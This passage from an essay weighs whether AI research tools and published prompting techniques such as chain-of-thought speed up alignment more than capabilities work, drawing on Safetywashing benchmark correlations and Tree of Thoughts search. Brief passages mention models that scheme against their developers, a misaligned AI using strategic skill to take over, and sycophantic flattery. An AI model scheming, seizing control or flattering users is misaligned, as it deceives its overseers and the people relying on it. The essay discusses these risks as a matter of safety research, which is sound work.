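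Demski concluded that developers should treat closing the gap as a safety priority, whatever its cause. He wanted models, including those sold to the public, to speed up safety research more than capabilities research.

### Pairing engineers with safety researchers

Demski proposed pairing engineers who work on language models with safety researchers. The engineers would build tools, and the researchers would try them in their own work and report what was wrong. A pair could be two people or two organisations. He insisted that the researchers have an approach to alignment other than "use AI to speed up alignment". Otherwise, everyone involved would be working on the tool instead of on alignment itself.

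He also wanted a better way to correct a model than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In his sketch, the researcher highlights the part of an answer that is wrong. The software suggests corrections, and she picks one or writes her own. The software then drafts a change to the model's constitution, the written principles that developers train it to follow, so that the model avoids the mistake. It also generates examples of how the model would behave after the change. She can check these for side effects and revise the wording before she accepts it.

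Like Kees and janus, Demski preferred collaboration to autonomy. He complained that chat models behave like a nervous intern who runs off to write a report before hearing the whole request. He thought companies lean towards autonomy because finished works are convenient training data, a button is easier to imagine than a way of working together, and the managers who control budgets like buttons. But he would train the model on researchers' feedback, which *Cyborgism* treated with much more caution.

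A commenter asked whether people planning data centres or studying reinforcement learning would also like an AI that could collaborate on complex topics. They summed up the plan as "building very generally useful AI, but the good guys will be using it first".

Demski answered the objection differently for each part of his proposal. He said that training on safety researchers' feedback would improve a model's help with safety research in particular, and that the project would check that it did. He admitted that other fields could use the feedback tools too, but thought this would only slightly worsen a problem developers already have, deciding when a model should help and when it should refuse. He accepted the objection to his plan to connect models to proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematical proofs.

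Demski's first answer matters most and is the least certain. Some of what a model would learn from the feedback is specific to alignment, such as which papers exist and what their terms mean. But his main complaints were that models flattered him, failed to criticise his ideas and reasoned by "vibes" rather than logic. A model without those faults would be more useful to any researcher. Another reader worried that collaborative models might multiply everyone's efforts equally, while more people work on capabilities than on alignment, and Demski agreed.

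His own experience suggests that training on a narrow subject can have wide effects. Anthropic trained Claude with a method called Constitutional AI and, by his account, only wanted Claude to know some basic facts about itself. Yet whenever he discussed an alignment problem with Claude, it tried to make Constitutional AI the solution, sometimes with incoherent arguments. He called such clever generalisation a "double-edged sword" and wanted tools that would search for unintended consequences. One reader suspected that the training method, rather than the facts Claude was taught, had produced the enthusiasm. Either way, the example shows a topic spreading, so it is weaker evidence that a reasoning skill would spread.

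### Bringing particular skills forward

In 2026 the debate moved from research assistants to AI systems that would take over the research. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by Greenblatt and Stastny, considers a stage when AI systems do nearly all the work of aligning their successors and making strategic decisions. These systems would need to be good at reasoning about confusing concepts, anticipating safety problems, and making choices when feedback is poor or absent.

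Greenblatt and Stastny expect AI companies to neglect some of these skills, because the companies gain most from abilities that sell and that they can test quickly. People might then be unable to hand safety work to models until the models are much stronger overall, and stronger models are more likely to scheme (secretly work against their developers). So Greenblatt and Stastny want AI to become able to fully automate safety work sooner, relative to when more dangerous abilities arrive. This is differential progress applied to the abilities of a single model.

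They want to avoid speeding up the development of dangerous capabilities, but concede that "some general acceleration might be unavoidable". They also exclude work on making models more useful in general, because success there would clearly speed up AI progress.

The training methods that Greenblatt and Stastny suggest show why the skills are hard to isolate. One is to train a model on problems that need similar judgement but have answers someone can score, such as forecasting, games with a lot of uncertainty, and some kinds of research taste. Another is to try many kinds of training and scale up whichever carry over best to the skill they want. They think training will very likely carry over substantially between domains in models this strong. The plan depends on this because nobody can score philosophy directly. But if practice at forecasting improves a model's philosophy, it may well improve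 the model's choice of machine-learning experiments too. Their list also includes research taste, the skill that a company short of chips wants most.

Wei Dai (2026), in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, proposed improving a different skill, strategy. An AI that was good enough at it might realise that letting AI systems improve themselves was too dangerous, and might help people arrange a pause. Dai had previously concentrated on making models better at philosophy, but he thought strategy might be easier because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is and developers can already train models in its simpler forms. The same reasons make strategy less specific to safety, because a company can use a good planner for almost anything.

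Several of Dai's readers expected strategic skill to improve along with general ability whether or not anyone worked on it. If they are right, working on it does little harm and little good. Another reader pointed out that many people already understand that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but lack the power to coordinate the world. Dai warned that if the AI systems weren't aligned, better strategic skill could help them take over. Someone in a separate discussion suggested instead building tools that improve the strategic judgement of groups of people, which is close to what Kees is now doing at Mosaic Labs. That avoids giving the skill to a misaligned AI, but a group at an AI company could use the tools too.

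### Shared bottlenecks

A critic of such proposals replied on LessWrong that alignment and capabilities research are mostly stuck on the same problems. Current models weigh evidence badly, reason poorly about messy concepts, and become unreliable when nobody can check the answer. These faults make them bad at both alignment research and AI research in general. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues supports this, since their agents managed the engineering but not choosing a research direction.

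The critic also doubted that anyone could improve one such skill without improving others. Training on logic puzzles has improved models' results on unrelated mathematics tests, and step-by-step prompting, which began as a simple trick, led to today's reasoning models. The critic accepted that philosophy might be less useful for AI research than other conceptual skills, but asked whether a model could be good at philosophy without being good at messy thinking in general.

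The critic also argued that when people want to hand alignment research to AI, the obstacle will be trust rather than skill. Skill will probably come with general AI progress, but nobody yet knows how to prevent even ordinary failures such as flattery, so the critic would rather work on trust directly. This argument applies less to a tool like Loom, where a person reads every passage and decides what to keep. The person needs much less trust in the model, but still has to notice its mistakes.

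The critic also pointed out that supporters of these projects often say the neglected skills would be easy to improve, but when asked about harm, they say that companies spending billions on AI have already found all the easy improvements. These claims can't both be true if the skills overlap with capabilities.

If Greenblatt and Stastny are right about commercial incentives, companies may have left easy gains in conceptual reasoning because they can't score it. Those gains could still speed up capabilities research, because once somebody showed how to train judgement without a score, companies could copy the method and would have strong reason to. The projects are harmless only if the overlap with capabilities research is small, and the arguments about choosing experiments suggest that it isn't. The critic didn't claim that harm was certain, but called this kind of acceleration a bad bet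 among others that look equally promising.

### Whether any technique is safe in itself

Another common defence is that somebody else would soon have made the same advance. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, making this case about training on human ratings, which helps turn a base model into an assistant. He thought others would increasingly have developed it anyway, and that incidental capabilities progress from safety research is probably a small part of the total.

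The essay replies that machine learning, like a market, becomes efficient only when competition is heavy and people with relevant information work to make it so. Good techniques can therefore go unnoticed for some time, and D, the delay before the industry would have found the technique, may be larger than it looks.

Training on human ratings is also the usual example of the more general view that no technical advance is safe in itself. Researchers wanted a way to make models do what people intend, and the method they developed also made the models much easier to sell. On this view, nobody can tell from a technique alone whether it reduces risk, because that depends on who uses it, what they build with it and how others respond. Some people conclude that only laws or shared norms can reduce the risk beyond a certain point, since the least worried developers will otherwise use every advance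 to go faster.

Any technique that improves a model's reasoning can help capabilities research as well as alignment research. Not all techniques are equally risky, though. An index of alignment papers could in principle help someone at an AI company, but far less than a model that reasons better would.

### Looking for a narrow improvement

The critic said they would change their mind if shown an example of someone improving a narrow ability in language models without a general mechanism that would work elsewhere.

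The AI Safety Chatbot, discussed in the comments under Demski's essay, is a partial example of such a tool. It answers questions by searching a collection of alignment writing, including forum posts and technical papers, and putting the relevant passages into a language model's context. This makes the model better informed only about alignment. The method, called retrieval, is general, but it was already in common use, so the chatbot gave capabilities researchers nothing new. However, the chatbot adds to the model's knowledge without improving its judgement. One of the people working on it expected it to be useful at first mostly as a way to access existing knowledge.

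*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) shows where narrow improvements are easier to find. The researchers tested whether safety benchmarks measure something other than general ability. They took 26 chat models' scores on ordinary capability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the tests on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. That combination explained about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capabilities score. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed (the Spearman correlation).

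For comparison, math scores on the SAT and ACT, the American college entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5%, and the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation under 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Material for research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
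| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Material for research on supervising stronger AI | 77.7% |
| Calibration error | Knowing how likely an answer is to be right | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to defeat refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

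Scores on around half of the benchmarks closely followed general ability. A company could raise those scores by training a larger model and report the gain as progress in safety, which is what the paper's title refers to.

Ren and colleagues show with an example how a measure can mix the two. The Brier score measures the squared gap between a model's stated confidence and what turns out to be true, and it splits into two parts:

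Brier score = E[(p − c)²] + E[p(1 − p)],

where c is the stated confidence, p is how often answers given with that confidence are right, and E is the average over answers. Lower is better. Suppose one model always says it is 90% sure and is right 90% of the time, while another always says 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both know exactly how reliable they are, so the first part is zero for both. But the second part is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the other, so the Brier score favours the more accurate model. Across language models it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. The first part alone, in the form of its square root, had the 20.1% in the table.

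A measure of how much a tool helps with alignment research would have the same problem. Part of any gain would come from better general reasoning and part from something specific to alignment, and a single score wouldn't separate the two.

In the table, the measures that separate most clearly from general ability are measures of behaviour, such as refusing, flattering or admitting doubt. Those that don't separate mostly test whether a model can answer difficult questions correctly. A developer can probably make a model less flattering without making it better at research, but a research tool needs the abilities that are hardest to separate from general ability.

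These correlations come from comparing different models, so they show what tends to change as models grow. A particular technique could still improve one ability alone. The models ranged from half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of the time, and such a wide range tends to raise correlations. None of the benchmarks tests alignment research itself, and the models are now old.

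Ren and colleagues also criticise the kind of argument *Cyborgism* relied on. They found that plausible verbal reasoning poorly predicted which benchmarks would be separate from capabilities, and they call alignment theory a counterproductive way to choose machine learning research. If they are right, a tool that speeds up theorists might be harmless but not very useful. Their results don't show this, since they tested intuitions about benchmarks, and they grant that speculation can help people foresee how AI might fail. But the claim that research done mostly in words gains more from a text tool is also an intuition, and nobody has tested it.

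The experiment outlined earlier, which compares researchers with and without Loom on alignment and capabilities questions, would test whether Loom helps only alignment research, as long as the model stayed the same throughout. If scores rose from 30 to 50 on alignment tasks and from 30 to 45 on capabilities tasks, most of the improvement would probably not be specific to alignment. Demski promised that his project would check for this, though he didn't say how.

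### Data, interface and users

A tool could be specific to alignment through its data, through its interface, or through who may use it.

Data is the most promising way to make a tool specific to alignment research. A collection of alignment papers, unpublished notes and records of failed ideas would help few people outside the field. But the benefit is limited by the share of research time it affects. Suppose a theorist spends 15% of her time finding and recalling what others have written, and the collection lets her do this three times as fast. By Amdahl's law, she becomes 1.11 times as fast overall, with almost no effect on capabilities research. This gain is clear but small, well below the ratio of 1.5 in the earlier example. Training a model on researchers' corrections could achieve more, but the model would also learn habits of reasoning that are useful outside alignment.

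An interface gives much weaker protection. Nothing in Loom is specific to alignment, because the user sets the subject by writing the opening passage. Designers could add steps that suit alignment, such as a template for arguing that a system is safe or a prompt asking how a model might cheat on a proposed test, but a capabilities researcher would ignore these and use the tree. The features that would help a theorist most, such as support for comparing ideas that no experiment can settle, would also help a company decide which experiments to run on its chips.

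Restricting who may use a tool works whatever the tool does, as long as the restriction holds, but it doesn't make the tool itself specific to alignment research. Developers could instead let anyone use the tool and have the model refuse to help with capabilities research, as Demski's comparison with existing refusals suggests. However, base models don't reliably refuse requests. A filter that checked the user's request would also fail in the earlier seminar transcript example, where a single prompt produced both alignment and capabilities ideas. The filter would have to judge each continuation, and to do that well it would need to recognise promising capabilities ideas.

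## Did published prompting techniques raise what models can do for everyone?

Restricting who can use a tool doesn't stop people from sharing techniques that can be explained in a sentence. The best-documented example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to show its working. GPT-3 users discovered the technique in 2020, and researchers published and measured versions of it in 2021 and 2022. AI companies now train models to show their working without being asked.

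### Why writing out the steps helps

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the technique with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model that had to answer immediately answered 27. When the prompt included a similar problem solved step by step, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

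A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If it has to give the answer first, it must do the subtraction and the addition in one pass through the network. If it writes "23 − 20 =" first, the next token requires only the subtraction. The 3 then becomes part of the context, and the last step is just 3 + 6. In terms of conditional probabilities, the model needs only P(3 | question, 23 − 20 =) and then P(9 | question, 3 left, 3 + 6 =) to be high, which is much easier than making P(9 | question) high. OpenAI's developer guide *Techniques to improve reliability* (2022) points out that people work the same way, since most can work out 13 × 17 on paper but few can give the answer at once.

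Errors also compound across the steps of a problem. In *NN Inner Monologue*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives the example of a model that gets each step right 90% of the time, and so solves about 60% of five-step problems (0.9⁵). A model that gets each step right 99% of the time solves about 95%. Gwern thinks a company might have to make a model more than ten times larger to get that improvement by scale alone. He suggests that models don't show their working by default because people rarely do so in the texts that models learn from.

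Wei and colleagues tested other explanations for the improvement. To see whether the model simply benefits from producing more tokens, they had it write a row of dots as long as the equation, which did about as well as answering directly. To see whether the steps help by reminding the model of relevant facts, they had it write the steps after the answer, which didn't help either. Writing only the equation helped on problems with one or two steps but not much on harder ones. The improvement came from writing a chain of intermediate results, mostly in words, before the answer. The method worked only for models with around 100 billion parameters or more, while smaller ones wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

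### From AI Dungeon to Google

GPT-3 failed at most simple arithmetic, but early users of OpenAI's programming interface and of the game AI Dungeon found that it could often succeed if they set up a fictional dialogue in which a character solved the problem step by step. Gwern dates this discovery to July 2020.

Zachary Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020) is one of these early demonstrations. Robertson got GPT-3 to add up the list 9, 3, 4, 5 by using one copy to remove the first number from the list and another to add that number to a running total. He nearly gave up several times before finding prompts that worked. Two readers reported that they couldn't reproduce such results, and one got only confused answers. So in 2020 the technique took patience and skill, as Loom does.

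In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell described the practice in an academic paper, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They credited Gwern, Robertson and others, and wrote that people had mostly shared such techniques on blogs and social media. Their explanation was that demanding an immediate verdict takes away the model's "scratch space". In the earlier demonstrations, a person had guided the model through each step. Reynolds and McDonell argued that many tasks required neither a guide nor a specially written prompt, because GPT-3 had already learned many ways of working through a problem. It was enough to add a general phrase after the question, such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps."

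They didn't measure how much the phrase helped, and GPT-3 got one of their examples wrong. Asked for f(f(3)), where f(x) = x · x, it correctly found that f(3) is 9 but then answered 27 instead of 81. Another of their templates asked a fictional "Expert Generator" how to make sure that artificial general intelligence is aligned, and GPT-3 named Elon Musk as the best-qualified expert. The same paper therefore taught both a way of asking about alignment and a way of getting better answers to maths problems.

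In January 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google put eight worked examples in front of each question in GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models (PaLM was Google's own). In May, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the examples were unnecessary. Adding the phrase "Let's think step by step" raised the score of a version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set.

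They tried 16 phrases on MultiArith, including the one from the 2021 paper. Some of the results were:

| Text added before the model's answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "First," (from a paper on controlling robots) | 77.3% |
| "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." (Reynolds and McDonell) | 72.2% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
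| No added phrase | 17.7% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |

The older phrase added 54.5 points and the best one added 61, so about nine tenths of the gain had been available in print for 15 months. A reader in 2021 may not have been able to gain that much, since Kojima and colleagues tested the older phrase on a newer model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

Kojima and colleagues correctly write that Reynolds and McDonell never measured the phrase's effect. They are less fair in saying that the phrase was treated as specific to one task, because Reynolds and McDonell called it "generic" and tried it on a verbal analogy as well as on the maths problem.

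Judging by their citations, Wei and colleagues drew less on the hobbyists. Their main text cites Reynolds and McDonell only on how much results vary with the examples in a prompt. It cites three other works for the idea of intermediate steps. In 2017, Ling and colleagues trained a model to explain its solutions to maths problems in words. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built a larger set of such problems and trained a language model on it. Nye and colleagues, also in 2021, had models predict a program's output by first working through the program line by line.

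### Did hobbyists seed the reasoning models?

OpenAI previewed o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024. An OpenAI executive told The Atlantic that it differed fundamentally from the standard ChatGPT because it could "reason". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes such systems as specially trained relatives of ordinary language models. Users no longer have to ask for reasoning steps, because the model learned in training to write them.

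The prompting technique extends easily to training. A developer prompts a model to write out its working on thousands of problems, keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, and trains the model on those. The improved model can then produce the next batch. Gwern writes that by 2023 training on such text had become standard and had brought large gains in capability.

Players of a text game may have given the industry one of its most important ideas, but the evidence here shows only that the idea could have spread from them. Alex Reisner wrote about this in The Atlantic in 2026, in an article that Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists as "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning". Reynolds and McDonell thanked OpenAI for access to GPT-3, so the company had some contact with people working on this. *Misc. GPT-3 Information*, a public collection of tips, includes Gwern's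 advice to present a hard problem as a dialogue or another process with several steps. Kojima and colleagues took one of the phrases they tested from Reynolds and McDonell's 2021 paper.

But several groups may have found the technique independently, in which case hobbyists changed little by publishing it. In *Cyborgism*, janus says that other heavy users of GPT-3 also knew about it early on. Gwern says that the research group EleutherAI and then several academic groups "rediscovered" it. The robot researchers whose prompt began with "First," had found one that worked nearly as well as the best phrase in the table. Researchers had also been training models on written solutions since 2017, before GPT-3 existed, and OpenAI's own staff had published such work by 2021. Training on written steps is closer to what o1's makers did than any prompt is.

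On balance, the dates and citations suggest that the most important idea, teaching a model with worked solutions, was discovered independently. The hobbyists were first to a narrower finding, that a released model could already produce such solutions with prompting alone. Their work shaped one experiment by Kojima and colleagues. Whether it shaped anything inside OpenAI is unknown, since companies rarely publish where their ideas came from.

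Better evidence would have to come from dated records. Hobbyists deserve much of the credit if the first notes or messages on step-by-step training at OpenAI and Google mention AI Dungeon transcripts or the 2021 paper, and little if the notes start from the 2017 work on maths problems. Interviews would help less, because people who have since read the history may remember it as their own. Another test would compare how quickly companies found the techniques that hobbyists kept to themselves and the ones they posted in public. If companies found both equally quickly, posting made no difference.

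Andy Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, points out that the GPT-3 paper appeared 19 months before Wei and colleagues' paper, so a model that people already had turned out to be far more capable than they had thought. He concludes that it may be impossible to evaluate a model's abilities reliably before its release. For most of those 19 months, the trick was also public on some forums. The head start that janus claims for heavy GPT-3 users therefore depended on other people not noticing, or not believing, what hobbyists posted.

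By the formula for releasing a technique early, adopting this one in July 2020 instead of January 2022 would have brought dangerous AI three months closer if it made capabilities research 20% faster, and a little under a month closer if 5%. The industry didn't react that quickly, so the hobbyists' posts probably brought it closer by much less than that.

Benchmark scores may have done more to spread the technique than game transcripts did. An odd transcript convinces few people, but a table showing that one sentence added to the prompt raised a model's score from 18% to 79% is hard to ignore, and any company can repeat the test in an afternoon. The 2022 papers gave everyone both the phrase and a reason to use it. An alignment group that wants to keep its techniques private probably risks more by publishing a clear benchmark result than by publishing a strange blog post.

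### How much training is a prompt worth?

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares many techniques for improving a model after its initial training. It groups them into prompting, scaffolding, tool use, choosing among several solutions, and generating data for further training. Because the techniques help with different tasks, the paper uses a common measure called the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique.

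Suppose a model trained with $100 million of computing power scores 40% on a test, and a new technique raises the score to 55%. If reaching 55% without the technique would take five times as much computing power in training, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is 5, and it raises the score as much as another $400 million of computing power would. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20, while fine-tuning a model for them typically cost less than 1% as much as its original training. If the computing power used to train the strongest models grows fourfold every year, a gain of 5 equals about 14 months of growth.

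This 2023 estimate relies on other people's published results rather than new experiments, and it depends heavily on the test. Without written steps, scores on hard maths problems barely rose as models grew. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, solved 12.5% of GSM8K without the added phrase, compared with 10.4% for the much smaller GPT-3 model. The phrase raised PaLM's score to 43%. When scores hardly improve with scale, no practical amount of additional training matches the phrase, so its compute-equivalent gain is very large. But on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the same phrase lowered the GPT-3 model's score from 68.8% to 64.6%. A single factor for each technique leaves out this variation. The factors for several techniques also can't be multiplied together, since two of them may fix the same weakness.

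The PaLM results also show how much the scaffold, the software around a model, matters. Scaffolds are almost as old as step-by-step prompting. Robertson had copied the numbers between his two copies of GPT-3 by hand, but Reynolds and McDonell used a program that checked, after each token, how likely the model was to continue with "Thus, the correct answer is". When that likelihood peaked, the program inserted those words and collected the answer.

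A later scaffold had the model solve each problem many times and took the most common answer. Kojima and colleagues list the scores for PaLM on GSM8K:

| What surrounds the same PaLM model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No added phrase | 12.5% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 43.0% |
| The phrase, plus a majority vote | 70.1% |
| Worked examples | 56.9% |
| Worked examples, plus a majority vote | 74.4% |

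The lowest and highest scores differ by a factor of six, although the model is the same. A benchmark score therefore describes a model together with its set-up, and anyone who compares two models has to hold the set-up constant. PaLM, not the software, did the reasoning, because it wrote every step. Voting may not help as much on other tasks, because it requires answers that either match or don't, like the number at the end of a maths problem, and two good proposals for an alignment experiment will rarely match.

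These gains reach everyone. Davidson and colleagues warn that controlling such techniques may be difficult, because so many people can improve a model after its release. Finding one is capabilities research by the definition that Kees and janus use. A few alignment researchers skilled at prompting could, in principle, discover a technique that improves a model as much as a far larger training run would, and they couldn't stop a company from using it once it was known.

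### What happens once models absorb a technique

A prompting trick usually loses its value. "Let's think step by step" helped because the model wouldn't otherwise have written out its steps, so it adds little once a company trains a model to do that by itself.

Kojima and colleagues' results show an early sign of this. With eight worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 already wrote out its steps and solved 93.0% of MultiArith. Adding the phrase gave 92.8%. On the harder GSM8K, adding the phrase to the worked examples raised the score from 48.7% to 51.5%, a small gain compared with the 30 points it added when used alone. The worked examples already provided nearly all of the phrase's benefit, and training provides it more fully.

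OpenAI's guide for getting GPT-3 to reason now has a notice that it is archived and may refer to outdated models. The notice is weak evidence, since any guide to old software goes out of date.

Written steps still matter a great deal. Woodruff and colleagues estimate in the title of a 2026 study, listed in Gwern's directory, that the strongest models succeed half the time on problems that take about three minutes when they work without written steps. OpenAI's agents, which can write as much as they need, complete some tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, although often with human help. Written steps raise scores, but it is still unsettled whether they show how a model really reaches its answer, and Wei and colleagues left open whether the network was "actually" reasoning at all.

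It is only partly good news for people who worry about spillover that knowing the right prompt matters less now. Knowing the phrase gave users an advantage in 2021. That advantage has gone because the ability is now part of the models, where it benefits every user, including researchers who train the next ones. This is reassuring only if companies would have trained models this way without the hobbyists and the published papers. It seems likely that they would have done so without the hobbyists, given the earlier work on maths problems. It is less clear that they would have done so without the 2022 measurements, which showed the whole industry how much there was to gain.

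Fading also limits how long alignment researchers benefit. In the example of the tool that doubles both speeds, alignment researchers needed to keep the tool to themselves for ten years, but step-by-step prompting stayed a specialist's trick for only about a year and a half.

### Does skill with an interface fade too?

The part of a Loom user's skill most like prompting is writing the passage the model starts from. Reynolds and McDonell asked a mid-sized version of GPT-3 to translate French, using the plain format from OpenAI's paper, and it scored 18.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. When the prompt introduced a "masterful French translator", the score rose to 32.9. In many of the failures with the plain format, the model continued in French instead of translating. Chat assistants don't need this introduction, because their developers have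 trained them to do what the user asks.

Someone who works with a base model still needs such framing, though, so her skill stays useful as long as she has base models to use. It is less useful to a company whose staff work through assistants and agents, which lowers the risk of spillover.

Another part of the skill is selection. How much a person gains by choosing from a batch depends on how often a single continuation is good enough:

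| Chance that one continuation is good | Chance that at least one of five is good | Gain from choosing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 18 points |
| 50% | 97% | 47 points |
| 90% | almost 100% | 10 points |

This assumes that the draws are independent and that she recognises a good one. As models improve, the value of choosing among continuations first rises and then falls. janus reported that four out of four continuations from GPT-4's base model were often correct and insightful, which left little to gain by choosing for correctness. But researchers can respond by asking harder questions, for which good continuations are rare again. janus also selects for direction, which still matters when every continuation is correct, because a researcher still has to decide which of four good ideas to pursue.

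In *Cyborgism*, janus expects the remaining skill, a feel for how a model behaves, to carry over to stronger models because the methods mostly don't rely on GPT-3's temporary weaknesses. Janus's later experience with GPT-4 only partly supports this, since janus found the stronger model harder to redirect. This is one expert's impression of two models, and learning more would require a study that follows several users through several model generations.

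Companies may also find it harder to train a model to reproduce a person's choices than the effect of a phrase. Once a phrase makes a model write out its steps, developers can check the final answers to maths problems and train on the attempts that succeeded. A person using Loom picks one paragraph over another for reasons she may not be able to state, and there is no correct answer to check her choice against.

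## How does choosing branches by hand turn into automated search?

A person using Loom judges every continuation herself, so the method goes no faster than she reads. *Cyborgism* warns that even if the human does all the steering, it will be "really tempting to collect data about that human-generated agency and automate it". Two of the post's ideas for future tools move toward such automation. One is to have a smaller model run a local search and estimate features of what the main model might write. The other is to focus on kinds of thinking that can run in parallel, partly because people could scale them up if they weren't limited by human input.

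### The procedure as an algorithm

janus's routine comes to five steps:

1. Start with a text.
2. Generate n continuations of it.
3. Score each continuation.
4. Keep the best one, or the best few, and add it to the text.
5. Return to step 2, or go back to an earlier branch if nothing in the batch is good enough.

A simple program can do all of this except the scoring. In Loom, a person does the scoring, without using numbers. If a test or a model scores the branches instead, the same steps make up several standard search methods.

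Best-of-n sampling is the simplest form of automated search. The program generates n complete answers, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. It doesn't branch partway through an answer.

Beam search keeps b partial answers. At each step it extends them, scores all the extensions and keeps the best b. Traditionally, the score is the probability the model assigns to the text. With b = 1 and a person scoring, this is close to what janus does, except that beam search never returns to a branch it has dropped.

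In *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the language model does both the writing and the scoring. Each step, called a thought, can be a line of arithmetic or a whole paragraph. The model rates each partial solution, for example as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", or votes for the best of several. One version keeps the b best partial solutions at each step. Another follows the most promising branch until it is complete or its rating falls too low, then goes back and tries the next.

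Monte Carlo tree search also keeps a record of how well each branch has done. The program walks down the tree, adds a new branch, estimates its value (often by continuing it to the end) and updates the average score of every branch on the path. To choose where to go next, it favours branches with high averages but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. A common rule, called UCT, picks the branch with the highest

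Q + c√(ln N / n),

where Q is the branch's average score, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to its parent and c is a constant. Suppose branch A has succeeded 6 times out of 10 and branch B once out of 2. With c = 1.4, A gets 1.30 and B gets 2.06, so the program tries B next although its record is worse.

### How much depends on the scorer

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the model gets each step right half the time. With one sample per step, it solves the problem about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰). With five samples per step, at least one is right 97% of the time, so if a scorer always picks a right sample when there is one, the model solves the problem about 73% of the time. If the scorer picks a right sample only 80% of the time when there is one, the chance of getting each step right falls to 77.5%, and the chance of solving the problem falls to about 8%.

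| How often the scorer finds a right step when there is one | Five samples per step | Unlimited samples per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73% | 100% |
| 95% | 44% | 60% |
| 90% | 25% | 35% |
| 80% | 8% | 11% |

More samples barely help the weakest scorer. If the program chose at random among the five, it would be back at 0.1%, so generating alternatives doesn't help without some way to judge them.

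The search also needs far less generated text if the scorer can judge partial solutions. A perfect scorer that could judge only complete solutions would need about 1,330 of them to reach the same 73%, which is 13,300 steps of generated text instead of 50.

Yao and colleagues found the same effect in a real model. They gave GPT-4 a hundred hard rounds of the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. When the model wrote out its steps, it solved 4% of the rounds. When it wrote 100 solutions to each round, choosing the most common answer solved 9%, but at least one solution was correct in 49% of rounds. So the model could often write a correct solution that choosing the most common answer missed. About 60% of its attempts had already failed after the first step. Scoring each step as it was written raised the success rate to 45% when the program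 kept one branch and 74% when it kept five.

The scorer's mistakes hurt results on small crosswords, a harder task. The program solved 4 of 20 puzzles, but it would have solved 7 if it had always picked the best grid it reached. GPT-4 sometimes abandoned a correct branch because it didn't recognise a rare word, such as "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum".

A better generator can also make up for a poor scorer. If the model in the ten-step example got each step right 90% of the time, one sample per step would succeed 35% of the time, far more often than the weaker model does with five samples and the 80% scorer. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 cut the success rate of Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24 from 74% to 19%. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) is subtitled *Larger Models Excel in Generation, Not Discrimination*. If that holds for newer models, they will improve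 faster at writing continuations than at judging them, and good scorers will stay scarce.

### Training a scorer on human ratings

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used human judgements to train a scorer. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition maths problems, and paid workers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral.

Lightman and colleagues first collected ratings in a way much like Loom. At each step, labellers judged several alternative continuations and could write their own if all of them were bad. The software then chose a good step at random and continued the solution from there. They found this cumbersome because the alternatives were often repetitive and many solutions went through reasonable steps without getting closer to an answer. This phase supplied only about 5% of the ratings. Afterwards, they showed labellers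 complete solutions and had them stop at the first wrong step. They also selected solutions that the scorer rated highly but whose final answers were wrong, because rating these would improve the scorer most.

The finished set contained about 800,000 ratings of steps in 75,000 solutions. The scorer learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to rate a whole solution. Choosing the highest-rated of up to 1,860 solutions per problem, it got 78.2% of 500 test problems right. On 234 questions from recent school exams and maths competitions, it picked a correct solution from 100 candidates 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained only on whether final answers were right and 61.3% for a majority vote. The team used the same generator throughout, so these differences came entirely from better selection.

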